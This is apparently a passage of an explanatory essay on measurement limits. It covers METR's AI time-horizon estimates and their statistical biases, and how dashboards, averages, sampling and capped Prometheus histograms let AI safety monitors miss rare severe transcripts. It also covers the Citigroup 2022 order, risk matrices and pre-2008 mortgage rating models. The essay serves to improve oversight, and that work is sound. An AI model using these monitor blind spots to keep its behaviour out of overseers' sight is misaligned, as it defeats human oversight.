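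METR has since published a newer test in a capability update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026). The test adds tasks that would take humans far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The 16-hour warning therefore applies to measurements from the older tasks and is not a permanent limit of the method. But the full title of METR's update ends with "getting harder to measure", and if models keep improving, they will reach the limit of the longer tasks too.

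### A penalty that overstated the strongest models

Until 3 March 2026, a setting in METR's software made the strongest models look better than the data justified. The software was supposed to choose the $h$ and $\beta$ that make the results most probable. According to Barry, it instead maximised

$$C \times \text{(log-likelihood)} - \beta^2,$$

with the constant $C$ set to 10. The log-likelihood measures how well the curve fits the results. Subtracting $\beta^2$ is a form of regularization, a penalty that statisticians use to stop a fit from choosing extreme values when data are scarce. A large $C$ gives the data more weight and the penalty less. At 10, the penalty was still strong enough to make every curve slightly too flat.

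A flatter curve can move the 50% horizon either way, depending on where most of the useful data lie. Suppose the results for a strong model mainly show that it succeeds at 80% of two-hour tasks. With a slope of 0.8, the formula gives a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours. With a slope of 0.75, the curve falls more gradually from 80% to 50%, so the horizon is 12.7 hours, 12% more.

For a weak model, the useful data come from tasks longer than its 50% horizon. If it succeeds at 20% of two-minute tasks, the same change of slope lowers that horizon from about 21 seconds to 19. The change affects a model much less when it has plenty of results on both sides of its horizon, because those results constrain the middle of the curve.

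The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. It had a smaller effect on earlier models' 50% horizons, though it changed their 80% horizons more. The 14.5 hours that Becker remembered for Opus 4.6 presumably predates the correction, which would make the reduction to 12 hours about 17%. METR left the penalty in its code but made it negligible by raising $C$ to 100,000.

Hard-coded limits usually make extreme results look smaller, but this setting made them look larger. The 20% error was hard to notice because every task was scored correctly, every model had a plausible horizon, and the error was small next to an interval of 5 to 66 hours.

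The interval didn't account for this error either, because METR calculated it by repeating the same fit on random samples of its data. If the fit was too flat every time, every repetition had the same bias. The error also made recent progress look a little faster, since it raised new models' horizons more than old ones'. A 20% correction implies that a horizon was overstated by 25%, which is equivalent to about six weeks of progress at the rate METR measured for models released since 2023.

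### How much other choices change the estimate

After the correction, Barry looked for other choices with a similar effect, focusing on Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time. In one experiment, Barry changed the data so that the model had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. This made its record strictly better, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

The logistic formula causes this because it predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. Models sometimes fail these tasks, and each such failure has a large effect on the fit. A failure where the curve predicted 99.9% success reduces the log-likelihood by $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$, as much as ten failures where it predicted 50%. These large reductions make the best-fitting curve flatter, which for a strong model means a longer 50% horizon. Removing the easy failures made the curve steeper and nearly doubled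 the model's 80% horizon, to more than two hours.

Barry tried eleven other ways of fitting the data. One multiplies every predicted probability by 0.995, so the model always has at least a 0.5% chance of failure. This hard-coded cap is useful because it stops a few careless mistakes on trivial tasks from affecting the estimate for 12-hour tasks. Another gives all models the same slope. Across the reasonable methods, estimates of Opus 4.6's 50% horizon differed by a factor of about 1.5, and estimates of its 80% horizon differed by a factor of 2.

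To compare the methods, Barry left out one family of tasks at a time and checked how well each method predicted the missing results. The version with a single slope for all models did best, but several others, including METR's, did nearly as well, so this test doesn't show which 50% horizon is right.

Other tests changed the tasks or their lengths.

| Change | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
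| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Treat tasks longer than 8 hours as 8-hour tasks | roughly 10 to 11 hours |
| Correct for errors in task lengths | 7.6 hours |
| Use private tasks only | 7.2 hours |
| Use private tasks only and correct for errors in task lengths | 5.3 hours |

Going by Barry's general result for recent models, the 8-hour cap reduces their horizons by 10–15%. Barry considered this cap conservative, because several tasks probably do take 8 hours or more. The small reduction suggests that the long horizons don't come from wildly overestimating how long a few tasks take. But some models still had horizons above 8 hours when no task in the data was longer than that, which shows how far the formula extrapolates.

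Errors in task lengths probably matter more. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of the researchers' estimates within a factor of 4. The highest of many noisy readings is usually too high, so METR has probably overestimated the lengths of many of the tasks that appear longest. These overestimates make a model that solves the tasks seem stronger than it is.

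Nobody can remove this noise directly, so Barry added more of it, measured how much the horizons rose, and extended the trend backwards to a point with no noise. For Opus 4.6, this reduced the 50% horizon by 36%, but the result is very uncertain. When Barry added about as much noise as the data already contain, the effect ranged from no change to an increase of 150%. Barry doesn't rule out a true reduction of anywhere between 0% and 60%.

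The difference between public and private tasks has another explanation. About 15% of the tasks are public, so a company could have trained a model on them. Removing them changed most models' 50% horizons by only 5–10% but reduced Opus 4.6's by 40%. Nearly all of that reduction came from five machine-learning research tasks that METR took from the RE-Bench benchmark. On four of these, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86–100% of its attempts, while its predecessor had succeeded in 0–50%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Barry attributes the reduction to Opus 4.6 being especially good at this type of task, which seems reasonable given its results on similar tests. If so, four tasks out of 228 account for most of the difference of nearly five hours.

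### Tasks, analysis and human times

Barry concludes that the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of analysis. METR's update of its own task set supports this. *Time Horizon 1.1* added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while the horizon of one GPT-4 version fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. By comparison, using reasonable alternative curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by at most 35%.

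The confidence intervals only partly account for the choice of tasks. METR repeatedly draws random task families, tasks and attempts from its data and recalculates the horizon each time. This shows how the estimate would vary with other selections of similar tasks. But a random draw from tasks of up to 30 hours never includes one of 100 hours, so the interval can't show how a model would do on much longer work.

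The times people take to complete the tasks are a third source of error. METR treats these times as exact. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons with uncertainty in the times included, and the confidence intervals became 14% wider. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, more than any of the alternative curves would. ErnestScribbler also found that accounting for people who failed a task would raise the horizons by 28–47%. Most of Barry's changes lower the estimates, but this one raises them, so it isn't clear that the published figures are too high overall.

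Doubling times changed by less than 10% in all of ErnestScribbler's variations. If every horizon is wrong by the same factor, the trend line moves up or down but keeps its slope. With a doubling time of 131 days, a factor of 2.3 shifts the date when models reach a given horizon by about five months. The trend itself could still be biased if METR hired stronger programmers for the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

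Even if human times were measured exactly, a task that takes a human ten times as long would not always be harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) replaced METR's formula with a more flexible one and refitted the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. In the new fit, difficulty for AI hardly rises with human time between 2 and 30 minutes, but rises steadily elsewhere. It is therefore much easier for AI to progress from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. The tasks take humans at most 30 hours, so they cannot show whether the steady rise continues for tasks of several weeks.

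On the evidence so far, Barry seems right about the relative size of the two problems. The choice of analysis is still worth checking, because anyone with METR's public code and data can do so in an afternoon, while developing better tasks takes months and a large budget.

### What a saturated test can support in a safety decision

Suppose a company plans to add safeguards to any model with a 50% horizon of 8 hours or more, and not to release any model with a 50% horizon of 100 hours or more. It tests a model and gets the same result METR got for Mythos Preview, an estimate of at least 16 hours with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

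The result is good evidence that the model has passed the first threshold, because the whole interval is above 8 hours and the estimate is based on tasks the model attempted. The conclusion isn't certain, since errors in the task lengths could have inflated the estimate. If Barry's correction for Opus 4.6 applied equally to this model, the lower end would drop to about 5.4 hours. But if the company is wrong that the model has passed the threshold, it has only added safeguards it didn't need yet.

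The longest task takes 30 hours, so the company has not observed the model on anything near the second threshold of 100 hours, and running the same tasks more often would not change that. A manager could still easily take the top of the interval, which is well below 100 hours, as proof that the model is safe to release. A saturated test can show that a model has reached a level of ability within the test's range, but it can't show that the model is below a danger threshold above that range.

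The same test can still clear weaker models. METR's interval for GPT-5 on the January task set ran from about 2 to 8 hours. If the danger threshold were 16 hours, this would be reasonable evidence that GPT-5 was below it, provided that the agent software and token budget had brought out most of the model's ability. A company could use the old test as a cheap first check and run expensive tests only on models that score near its limit.

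METR could also measure the horizon at a higher success rate. An 80% horizon of one or two hours is in a range where METR has many tasks, so the ceiling affects it less than the 50% horizon, though it still varies by a factor of 2 with the choice of curve. A much higher success rate doesn't work. With a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the 99% horizon would be about 20 seconds at a slope of 0.6 and 2.3 minutes at a slope of 0.8. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because an accurate figure would need many more tasks and would be very sensitive to broken ones.

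For some dangers, the 10% horizon is arguably more relevant than the 50% horizon. Someone who uses AI to attack a computer network, for example, may be able to try many times and need only one success. Under the formula, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has a 10% horizon of 187 hours at a slope of 0.8 and 467 hours at a slope of 0.6. These are 6 and 16 times the length of METR's longest task in the January set. A test's tasks can therefore be far too short to measure a model's 10% horizon even when its 50% horizon still looks measurable.

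Passing a threshold on a test also doesn't prove that a model can do equally long work in practice. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, which is often not true of real projects. In one study in METR's *Notes*, maintainers of software projects reviewed code that had passed SWE-bench Verified's automated tests and would have rejected roughly half of it. A company might reasonably use such evidence to argue that a model with a long time horizon is less dangerous than it seems, but the safety argument would then depend on that evidence and not on the time horizon.

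An imprecise estimate can still help check a forecast. In January 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. Only weeks later, the horizon for Opus 4.6 was estimated at 12 hours. Cotra didn't take that number literally and described the test as nearly saturated, but still concluded that the January forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

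Testers need other evidence to make decisions about models above the test's ceiling. METR's November update includes tasks that depend on judgment, and models are still far from perfect on them. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. These failures show more about current weaknesses than another success on a saturated test would. However, a task that no model ever completes has the same problem as a saturated test, because the results can't show which model is closest to succeeding.

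METR has also studied the effect people are worried about directly. Earlier in November, it published a study suggesting that AI might be doubling the speed of Anthropic's AI progress. This kind of study has no longest task, so it has no ceiling that would hide a very large effect. But much of the published version is redacted, so outsiders cannot check most of the evidence.

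## Thresholds, averages and displays in monitors and risk dashboards

Even when a monitor gives a severe event the right score, the people responsible for the system may never see it. They usually work from a summary, such as an average, a percentile, a chart or the first rows of a list. The event can be missing from all of these even though its record is still intact in a database.

### Ten severe transcripts in 10,000

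Suppose a monitor scores 10,000 transcripts from 1 (harmless) to 10 (severe). Ten of them score 10 and the other 9,990 score 1. The mean is

$$\frac{9990 \times 1 + 10 \times 10}{10{,}000} = 1.009,$$

which a dashboard with one decimal place shows as 1.0. The 99th percentile, which is the score in position 9,900 when the scores run from lowest to highest, is 1. Even the 99.9th percentile is 1.

The table compares these transcripts with two other sets of 10,000. In each set, all the transcripts not mentioned score 1.

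| Summary | 10 score 10 | 90 score 2 | 200 score 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.009 | 1.009 | 1.18 |
| 99th percentile | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Maximum | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Number scoring 8 or more | 10 | 0 | 200 |

The mean is the same whether ten transcripts are severe or 90 are barely worse than harmless. The 99th percentile doesn't depend on the top 100 scores, so it stays at 1 when 100 transcripts score 10 and jumps to 10 when one more does.

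The maximum reveals even one severe case, but it is the same for 10 cases as for 200, and a judge model can inflate it by scoring one transcript wrongly. It also tends to rise with the number of transcripts, so a busy week can look worse than a quiet one. The count shows how common severe cases are, but it depends on the threshold someone chooses. If the ten transcripts had scored 7, they would have fallen below the threshold and the count would be zero. A dashboard that shows both the maximum and the count avoids most of these problems.

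Averages are less misleading when the quantity has no cap. If the ten transcripts had each caused $10 million of damage, the mean cost would be $10,000 per transcript, which would be hard to overlook. The mean score is only 1.009 partly because the rating scale capped each disaster at 10.

Averaging different tests can also hide an extreme score. The Center for AI Safety's Risk Index, for example, averages six tests. A model that scores 60 on one test and 0 on the others gets 10 overall, the same as a model that scores 10 on all six, although the first might have one serious weakness and the second none.

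Sampling can also exclude severe transcripts. If the monitor scores a random 1% of the 10,000 transcripts to save money, it has a 90% chance of missing all ten severe ones. With a 10% sample, the chance is still 35%. The monitor would have to score about 26% of the transcripts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

### Bursts, charts and axes

Monitors often average over time too. Prometheus is a widely used open-source system that collects measurements from running software. The *Query functions* section of its manual describes `rate()`, which calculates the average increase per second over a window the user chooses.

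If an agent sends 600 unwanted emails in ten seconds and then stops, it sends 60 a second during the burst but averages only 2 a second over five minutes. An alert set at a five-minute average of 10 a second would not fire, because reaching that average takes 3,000 emails. The person who set the threshold may have had a much smaller burst in mind.

Users can also require a condition to last for some time before an alert fires. This prevents alerts about momentary fluctuations, but a ten-second burst may end before the alert can fire. Another function, `irate()`, uses only the last two readings, so it reacts faster. The manual recommends `rate()` for alerts because brief changes can restart the waiting period, and notes that graphs made up of rare spikes are hard to read. That advice is reasonable for a web server, but in safety monitoring the main purpose of the graph may be to show rare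 spikes.

Charting software averages readings again when there are more of them than the chart has pixels across. A month of readings taken every minute contains 43,200 values, or 40 per pixel on a chart 1,080 pixels wide. If the software averages each group of 40, a single reading of 100 among zeros appears as 2.5. Drawing the maximum of each group would preserve the spike without enlarging the chart.

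A chart whose vertical axis is fixed from 0 to 10 can't show a reading of 100. An axis that adjusts automatically shows the spike but squeezes ordinary readings into the bottom tenth. A logarithmic axis makes room for both but is harder to understand. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey of professional ecologists in which 93% of respondents correctly interpreted graphs with ordinary scales, but only 56% did so with logarithmic ones.

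### How a ten-minute hang becomes 10 seconds

Prometheus can lose an extreme value even when the user asks for the maximum. Its classic histograms count how many response times fall into each of a fixed set of ranges, called buckets, rather than storing each time. HexDocs' *prometheus_buckets* documents one library's default boundaries, which run from 0.005 to 10 seconds. Anything slower goes into a final bucket with no upper limit.

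Prometheus estimates a percentile by finding the bucket that contains it and interpolating between the bucket's two edges. The final bucket has only a lower edge, so Prometheus returns that edge instead. If that edge is 10 seconds, the user sees "10" when the correct answer is "at least 10 seconds".

For example, if 980 requests take 0.4 seconds each and 20 hang for ten minutes, the true 99th percentile is 600 seconds, but Prometheus reports 10 seconds for both the 99th percentile and the maximum. An alert set to fire when the 99th percentile exceeds 15 seconds can never fire, however long the requests hang.

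An analyst can recover some of the lost information. The bucket counts show that 20 requests took more than 10 seconds, and Prometheus also stores the total time of all requests, here 12,392 seconds. The mean is therefore about 12.4 seconds, which is higher than the reported maximum, so that maximum must be wrong. The other 980 requests are in the bucket from 0.25 to 0.5 seconds, so they account for between 245 and 490 seconds. The 20 slow requests therefore took between 595 and 607 seconds on average. An analyst can't find the longest request this way, and a request that is still hanging is normally missing from the data, because programs usually record a duration when the request ends.

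Docs.rs' *Constant prometheus::DEFAULT_BUCKETS*, the manual page for another library with the same defaults, says the default buckets suit the response times of a network service and that users will most likely need to define their own. AI agents often work for minutes or hours, so with these defaults nearly all of their tasks would land in the final bucket, and almost every percentile would be reported as 10 seconds.

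Newer "native" histograms largely solve the problem. According to Prometheus' *Native Histograms*, they cover the full range of numbers that the software can store, with bucket boundaries that grow by a constant factor. If each boundary is about 9% higher than the last, a ten-minute hang falls in the bucket between 558 and 609 seconds, and Prometheus would estimate the 99th percentile in the example at about 583 seconds. If a histogram uses too much memory, the software can merge neighbouring buckets, which makes the estimates coarser but does not cap large values.

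Native histograms have been stable since Prometheus 3.8, but users of version 3 still have to turn on their collection. Few of the libraries that programs use to report measurements support them, according to Prometheus' *Histograms and summaries*. Users can convert classic histograms to the new format, but these keep the old boundaries and treat every value in the final bucket as equal to the last boundary.

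That manual also warns against averaging percentiles from several servers, which gives "statistically nonsensical values". Suppose ten servers handle equal numbers of requests. Nine have a 95th percentile of 0.2 seconds, and on the tenth every request takes 60 seconds. The average of the ten percentiles is about 6.2 seconds. But a tenth of all requests take 60 seconds, so the true 95th percentile is 60 seconds. Adding the bucket counts together before calculating the percentile avoids this error, if the buckets extend far enough to cover the slow requests.

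### The Citigroup order of May 2022

At Citigroup, a long list of warnings hid the most important one. On 2 May 2022, a trader at the bank's London broker wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) describes how the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for the dollar value. This created an order to sell $444 billion of shares across 349 stocks, more than 7,600 times the intended amount.

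The trader checked the order in a field that multiplied the number of units by the index price. The price feed was unavailable, so the software used a default of −1 instead of $7,684.40, and the field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Several other fields showed the correct total, but the trader did not check them.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader dismissed all the warnings that staff could override with one click. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks, counts 65 of the 711 as hard blocks that traders can't override. These stopped $248 billion of the order.

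The basket's total value was far above a $100 million warning limit, but the warning about it was at the bottom of the list. The trader would have had to go through about 40 screens to reach it. Because of the missing price, the warning would have shown only that the software could not calculate the total.

A shorter list might not have prevented the mistake. After the pop-up, a final confirmation box correctly showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader still clicked "OK".

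The FCA concluded that a hard block on the total value of a basket would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a block since May 2013, with a limit of $4 billion by 2022, but the London desk had none. London's hard block on value applied to each stock separately and was set at $2 billion, so a basket of 349 stocks could have reached almost $700 billion without triggering it.

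Other automatic controls suspended most of the remaining orders. The trader noticed an unexpected position and cancelled the rest about 14 minutes after sending the order. Citigroup had already sold $1.4 billion of shares by then. A major European share index fell just over 4% within five minutes of the basket starting to trade. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it about £61.6 million in total.

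One of the automatic controls suspended trading in a stock after its price moved by 15%. The limit had been 5% until March 2020, when staff raised it because the pandemic had made markets volatile. Nobody reviewed it again until after the incident. A 5% limit would have suspended more orders and reduced the amount sold. Citigroup restored the 5% limit four days after the incident and gave the London desk a $4 billion basket limit the following week.

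### Severity tables and risk matrices

Organisations often summarise rare dangers in a risk matrix, a table with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. Each hazard's cell determines its priority. The highest severity category usually has no upper limit. If that category is "over 1,000 deaths", an accident that kills 1,500 people and a pandemic that kills 1.5 million get the same severity rating.

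The New Zealand Government's *Using risk scales and matrices* advises senior managers to define the top of the severity scale, "severe, 5", by writing down the "maximum credible impact". This gives the scale a clear endpoint, but one that depends on what the managers find credible. If they underestimate the worst case, they will either score anything worse as a 5 or never discuss it.

Likelihood categories can be just as coarse. A study by Sutherland and colleagues used the five bands of the UK's National Risk Register: below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. The table combines these bands with a top severity category of "over 1,000 deaths".

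| Hazard | Chance | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths | Likelihood band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 1.5 million | 30,000 | 1–5% |
| B | 3% | 1,500 | 45 | 1–5% |
| C | 6% | 1,500 | 90 | 5–25% |

The matrix puts A and B in the same cell and C in a more serious one, although A's expected deaths are more than 300 times C's. The open-ended likelihood band at the top does little harm, because a certain event is only four times as likely as one with a 25% chance. The bottom band is more of a problem for rare catastrophes, because it gives a one-in-1,000 chance the same rating as a one-in-a-million chance.

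Cox (2008) analysed such problems mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* and found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards (for example, less than 10%). Cox calls the merging of very different risks "range compression". Matrices can also rate a smaller risk above a larger one, as in the example with A and C.

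When severe hazards tend to be less likely than mild ones, which is common, a risk matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Suppose probability and severity both run from 0 to 1, and the probability of every hazard equals 0.75 minus its severity. A simple matrix divides each axis at 0.5 and rates a hazard "low" if both values are below 0.5 and "medium" if one is above. A hazard with a probability of 0.7 and a severity of 0.05 is "medium", with an expected loss of 0.035. One with 0.375 for both is "low", but its expected loss is 0.14, four times as high. Every "low" hazard here has a higher expected loss than every "medium" one, so a manager who starts with the "medium" hazards addresses the smaller expected losses first.

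Multiplying category numbers adds another error. An article from Wolters Kluwer criticises guidance from the UK's Civil Aviation Authority for apparently doing this, because the numbers give only the order of the categories, not the distance between them. If severity and likelihood are each rated from 1 to 5, a catastrophe in the lowest likelihood band scores 5 × 1 = 5, the same as the mildest harm in the highest band.

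Cox recommends using risk matrices with caution and explaining the judgments behind them. Krisper's *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) discusses 24 problems and argues for replacing matrices altogether with quantitative methods. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner who defends matrices, considers them very effective for getting quick results in a workshop and for presenting data, but concedes that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings. In a reply to Cox, Talbot objects that the only table of consequences in Cox's paper is a poor example.

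Better definitions would reduce disagreement about which category a hazard belongs in, but they wouldn't separate 1,500 deaths from 1.5 million in a category that includes both. The defence is stronger when a matrix is only a display and the estimates behind each cell remain available, because people deciding how to spend a safety budget need those estimates.

There is less evidence about how people use matrices. Sutherland and colleagues found few experiments, so they ran two randomised online studies with 2,699 participants in total. Matrices did not always help people more than a short text did. Participants understood matrices better when the labels rose in the same proportions as the risks, such as 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5. That change is easy to make and shows how far apart the categories are, but it doesn't extend the top category.

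### False alarms and ignored alerts

The drawback of showing every extreme reading is that people can't examine them all. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* favours a process that shows senior managers the main risks without swamping them with information on less significant matters.

Citigroup's trading system produced 284 alerts within six seconds, each about an order of more than $25 million. The team that normally watched for these was on leave, and the person covering for it did not escalate them. A separate team's monitor had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed it up four hours later. The case is evidence that people miss alerts but weaker evidence of why they do, because the regulators don't blame alert fatigue, the tendency to ignore alerts after seeing too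 many.

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when the event is rare. Suppose a company's monitor checks a million transcripts a day, ten of them severe. It flags 90% of the severe ones and 0.1% of the others. This gives 9 real alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in 100 is real. Reading every flagged transcript, at five minutes each, would take about 84 hours of work a day.

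If the company's reviewers can read only 100 alerts a day and pick them at random, they will find 0.9 severe cases a day on average. If the company raises the threshold so that the monitor flags half of the severe transcripts and 0.01% of the others, the reviewers will get about 105 alerts a day, 5 of them for severe cases, and can read nearly all of them. They will find about five times as many severe cases, even though the monitor flags fewer of them. A lower threshold is therefore not necessarily safer when reviewers have limited time.

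Ranking the alerts by severity gives about the same result without discarding the rest. The reviewers read the top 100 and can read further on quiet days. Citigroup learned in 2018 that alerts need ranking, after an incident that cost it $2.7 million. The PRA found that the bank's monitoring system did not rank alerts by value or urgency, so staff handled them in sequence and saw one important rejection only after the market's closing auction. The bank's internal review recommended ranking alerts by value.

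Ranking needs a number without a low cap. If all 284 alerts say only "above $25 million", software can't tell which to put first.

Software can also combine related alerts. Citigroup's pop-up could have shown the basket's total value and the number of stocks over their limits in one line above the individual warnings. Filtering repeated alerts is sensible if the monitor still shows their number and combined value.

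When a mistake would be very harmful, the software can block the action until a second person approves it. This works only if approval is rarely required, since reviewers who approve dozens of routine requests a day may start clicking "OK" without reading them.

Reviewers can check the ranking by reading some of the alerts below the cutoff. In the example, about 4 severe cases remain among the 909 alerts that nobody reads. If reviewers also read 50 of those at random each day, they have about a 79% chance of finding at least one severe case within a week. They can then look into why the monitor ranked it so low.

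## Default ranges in forecasts and scenario models

A forecasting model can produce only the futures that its inputs, scenarios and time horizon allow, and users can assign probabilities only to those futures. Suppose a model offers three scenarios for house prices over the next five years: a rise of 10%, a rise of 5% and no change. Whatever weights a user chooses, the average forecast will be a rise of between 0% and 10%. Someone who expects a 20% fall can do no better than put all the weight on "no change".

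The time horizon can exclude outcomes too. If most bad loans fail in their fourth or fifth year, a three-year simulation will show small losses even when it includes a crash in the first year.

### The model that could not take a negative number

*The End* (Lewis, 2008), a magazine article about the collapse on Wall Street, profiles Steve Eisman, an investor who bet against US mortgage bonds before the crash. Eisman called Standard & Poor's (S&P), which rates the safety of bonds, and asked what would happen to default rates if house prices fell. According to Lewis, the man at S&P couldn't say, because the firm's model for house prices could not accept a negative number.

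This would be the same defect as the one in Interactive Brokers' price feed, with far larger consequences. But the story comes from one party to a phone call, and S&P disputed it in a letter, according to a note in *Compelling Read* (2009), a blog post that reproduces the passage.

At least one S&P model, LEVELS, did use falling prices to estimate the losses on a pool of mortgages. In a July 2007 notice, reproduced in CalculatedRisk's *S&P Changes Subprime Ratings Methodology* (2007), S&P states that LEVELS assumed a 22% fall in property values when testing bonds rated BBB or lower, and larger falls for higher ratings. S&P's president, Deven Sharma, later wrote that the firm had assumed some decline but not the extraordinary one that occurred (reported in Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery, *MBS Ratings and the Mortgage Credit Boom*, 2010).

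Lewis could still be right about the call. A model that forecasts house prices is different from one that calculates losses after a given fall, and Eisman may have asked about the first kind. The employee may also have been mistaken. The 2007 notice is evidence against the broader claim that S&P's software could not represent falling prices, but it doesn't show what any model could do when Eisman called.

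### A wide enough range with losses that were too small

S&P had also tested a housing crash. Asset Securitization Report's *S&P finds positive results from bubble scenario stress test* describes a scenario that ran from the second quarter of 2005 to the second quarter of 2008, with harsher assumptions for coastal areas than for the middle of the country. In the scenario, losses on subprime loans (loans to borrowers with weak credit histories) made in 2005 came to 5.82% of the pool, and only the lowest-rated bonds defaulted.

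The loss in S&P's test now looks far too low. In August 2005, analysts at a large investment bank estimated that a typical pool of subprime loans made that year would lose 17% if house prices fell by 5%. Part of the difference may come from the time horizon, since their figure covered the whole life of the deal and S&P's covered three years. Either way, a reader of S&P's test would have concluded that the bonds could survive a crash.

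In July 2007, S&P's chief economist expected property values to fall by an average of 8% between 2006 and 2008, which was well within the 22% that LEVELS assumed. Yet S&P was already revising other numbers. It raised the share of a loan that it expected to lose in a default from 33% to 40% when reviewing existing deals. For new deals, it raised the expected number of defaults on a common type of subprime loan by about 21%. Applied to the same pool, these two changes would increase the estimated loss by

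$$\frac{40}{33} \times 1.21 - 1 \approx 47\%.$$

Accepting a large fall in prices is therefore not enough if the model underestimates how borrowers will respond to it. In April 2007, Barnes (2007, *Testimony of Susan Barnes*) told a Senate subcommittee that S&P expected "likely minor home price declines" through most of the year, and losses of 5.25% to 7.75% on subprime loans in deals rated in 2006. By September, Tillman (2007, *Testimony of Vickie A. Tillman*) conceded that the collapse had been faster and more severe than S&P had anticipated, even though some of its data went back to the Great Depression.

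### The scenarios at Moody's

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC), the official US inquiry, looked most closely at Moody's, a rival of S&P. Its preliminary staff report, *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis* (2010), describes a model that Moody's introduced in 2003 for mortgages safer than subprime. The model ran every loan in a pool through 1,250 economic scenarios, each with its own path for interest rates, unemployment and house prices. House prices rose by about 4% a year on average across the scenarios.

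According to *The Mortgage Machine*, a chapter of the FCIC's final report, Moody's model could produce falling house prices but put little weight on a sharp nationwide fall. Moody's never increased that weight as prices climbed to record levels. Jay Siegel, a former Moody's manager who helped develop the model, told the inquiry that its statistics might have covered such a fall in some states, but that the national fall was more severe than the statistics indicated.

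Moody's began using a similar model for subprime loans only in late 2006. Its developers knew that the scenarios were too mild. Roger Stein, who led the work, told the FCIC that Moody's multiplied the highest loss among the 1,250 scenarios by a factor greater than two. The result determined how much protection a bond needed to get the top rating, Aaa. For example, if the highest loss was 10% and the factor was 2.2, Aaa bonds would need protection against losses of 22%.

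Moody's chose the factor to match its analysts' opinions, because the historical data gave no guidance on such large losses. Stein added that later experiments still did not produce large enough losses, even with data from the crash itself. So the top of the range was a human judgement, and anyone who wanted to challenge it had to know that the factor existed.

The scenarios also affected how independent the loans appeared to be. The FCIC's staff give the example of two bonds that each have a 50% chance of default, and a safer claim that fails only if both default. The safer claim fails 25% of the time if the defaults are independent, and 50% of the time if they always happen together. If each bond has a 5% chance of default, the two figures are 0.25% and 5%, which differ by a factor of 20, compared with 2 in the first case. A nationwide fall in house prices causes many defaults at once,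 so a model that rarely includes one will make a pool of mortgages look better diversified than it is.

Forecasts can also give too much weight to a boom. Ashcraft and colleagues note that Moody's forecast house prices partly from their recent growth, which would tend to make the forecasts more optimistic while prices were rising. But the limits of models don't fully explain the ratings. In a study of 3,144 mortgage deals, Ashcraft and colleagues found that, after adjusting for risk, rating standards became stricter from 2001 to 2004 and then looser until mid-2007. The looser period coincided with the peak in business. This fits the theory that agencies are more lenient when they can make more money, though the researchers don't consider their evidence conclusive.

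### Analysts who modelled the crash and thought it unlikely

Many analysts outside the agencies had no trouble modelling a fall in house prices. Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues, in *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis*, separate two questions that a forecaster had to answer. If $f$ is foreclosures, $p$ is house prices and $t$ is time, then

$$\frac{df}{dt} = \frac{df}{dp} \times \frac{dp}{dt}.$$

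The first factor on the right is how strongly foreclosures respond to prices, and the second is how prices change. The researchers read what analysts wrote from 2004 to 2006 and concluded that the analysts understood the first factor remarkably well but were wrong about the second.

The main example is an investment bank's report of August 2005. The bank estimated a 17% loss in its "meltdown" scenario, close to the 18.3% that market prices later implied for such a deal. But it gave this scenario a probability of only 5%, compared with 50% for a scenario in which prices rose by 5% and 15% for one in which they rose by 11%.

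At a probability of 5%, the meltdown added 0.85 percentage points to the expected loss. A reader who thought its probability was 50% could easily have raised that to 8.5 points, because the bank had published the scenario's probability and loss. Readers can't make this adjustment to a model that doesn't accept negative price changes.

Gerardi and colleagues also checked whether analysts could have estimated how foreclosures would respond to falling house prices from the data available at the time. Almost all subprime loans then in the standard industry database dated from 1998 to 2004, when prices were rising. The researchers fitted a common type of industry model using only data up to 2004, then gave it the actual path of prices after 2005. The model predicted a large rise in foreclosures, though smaller than the one that occurred.

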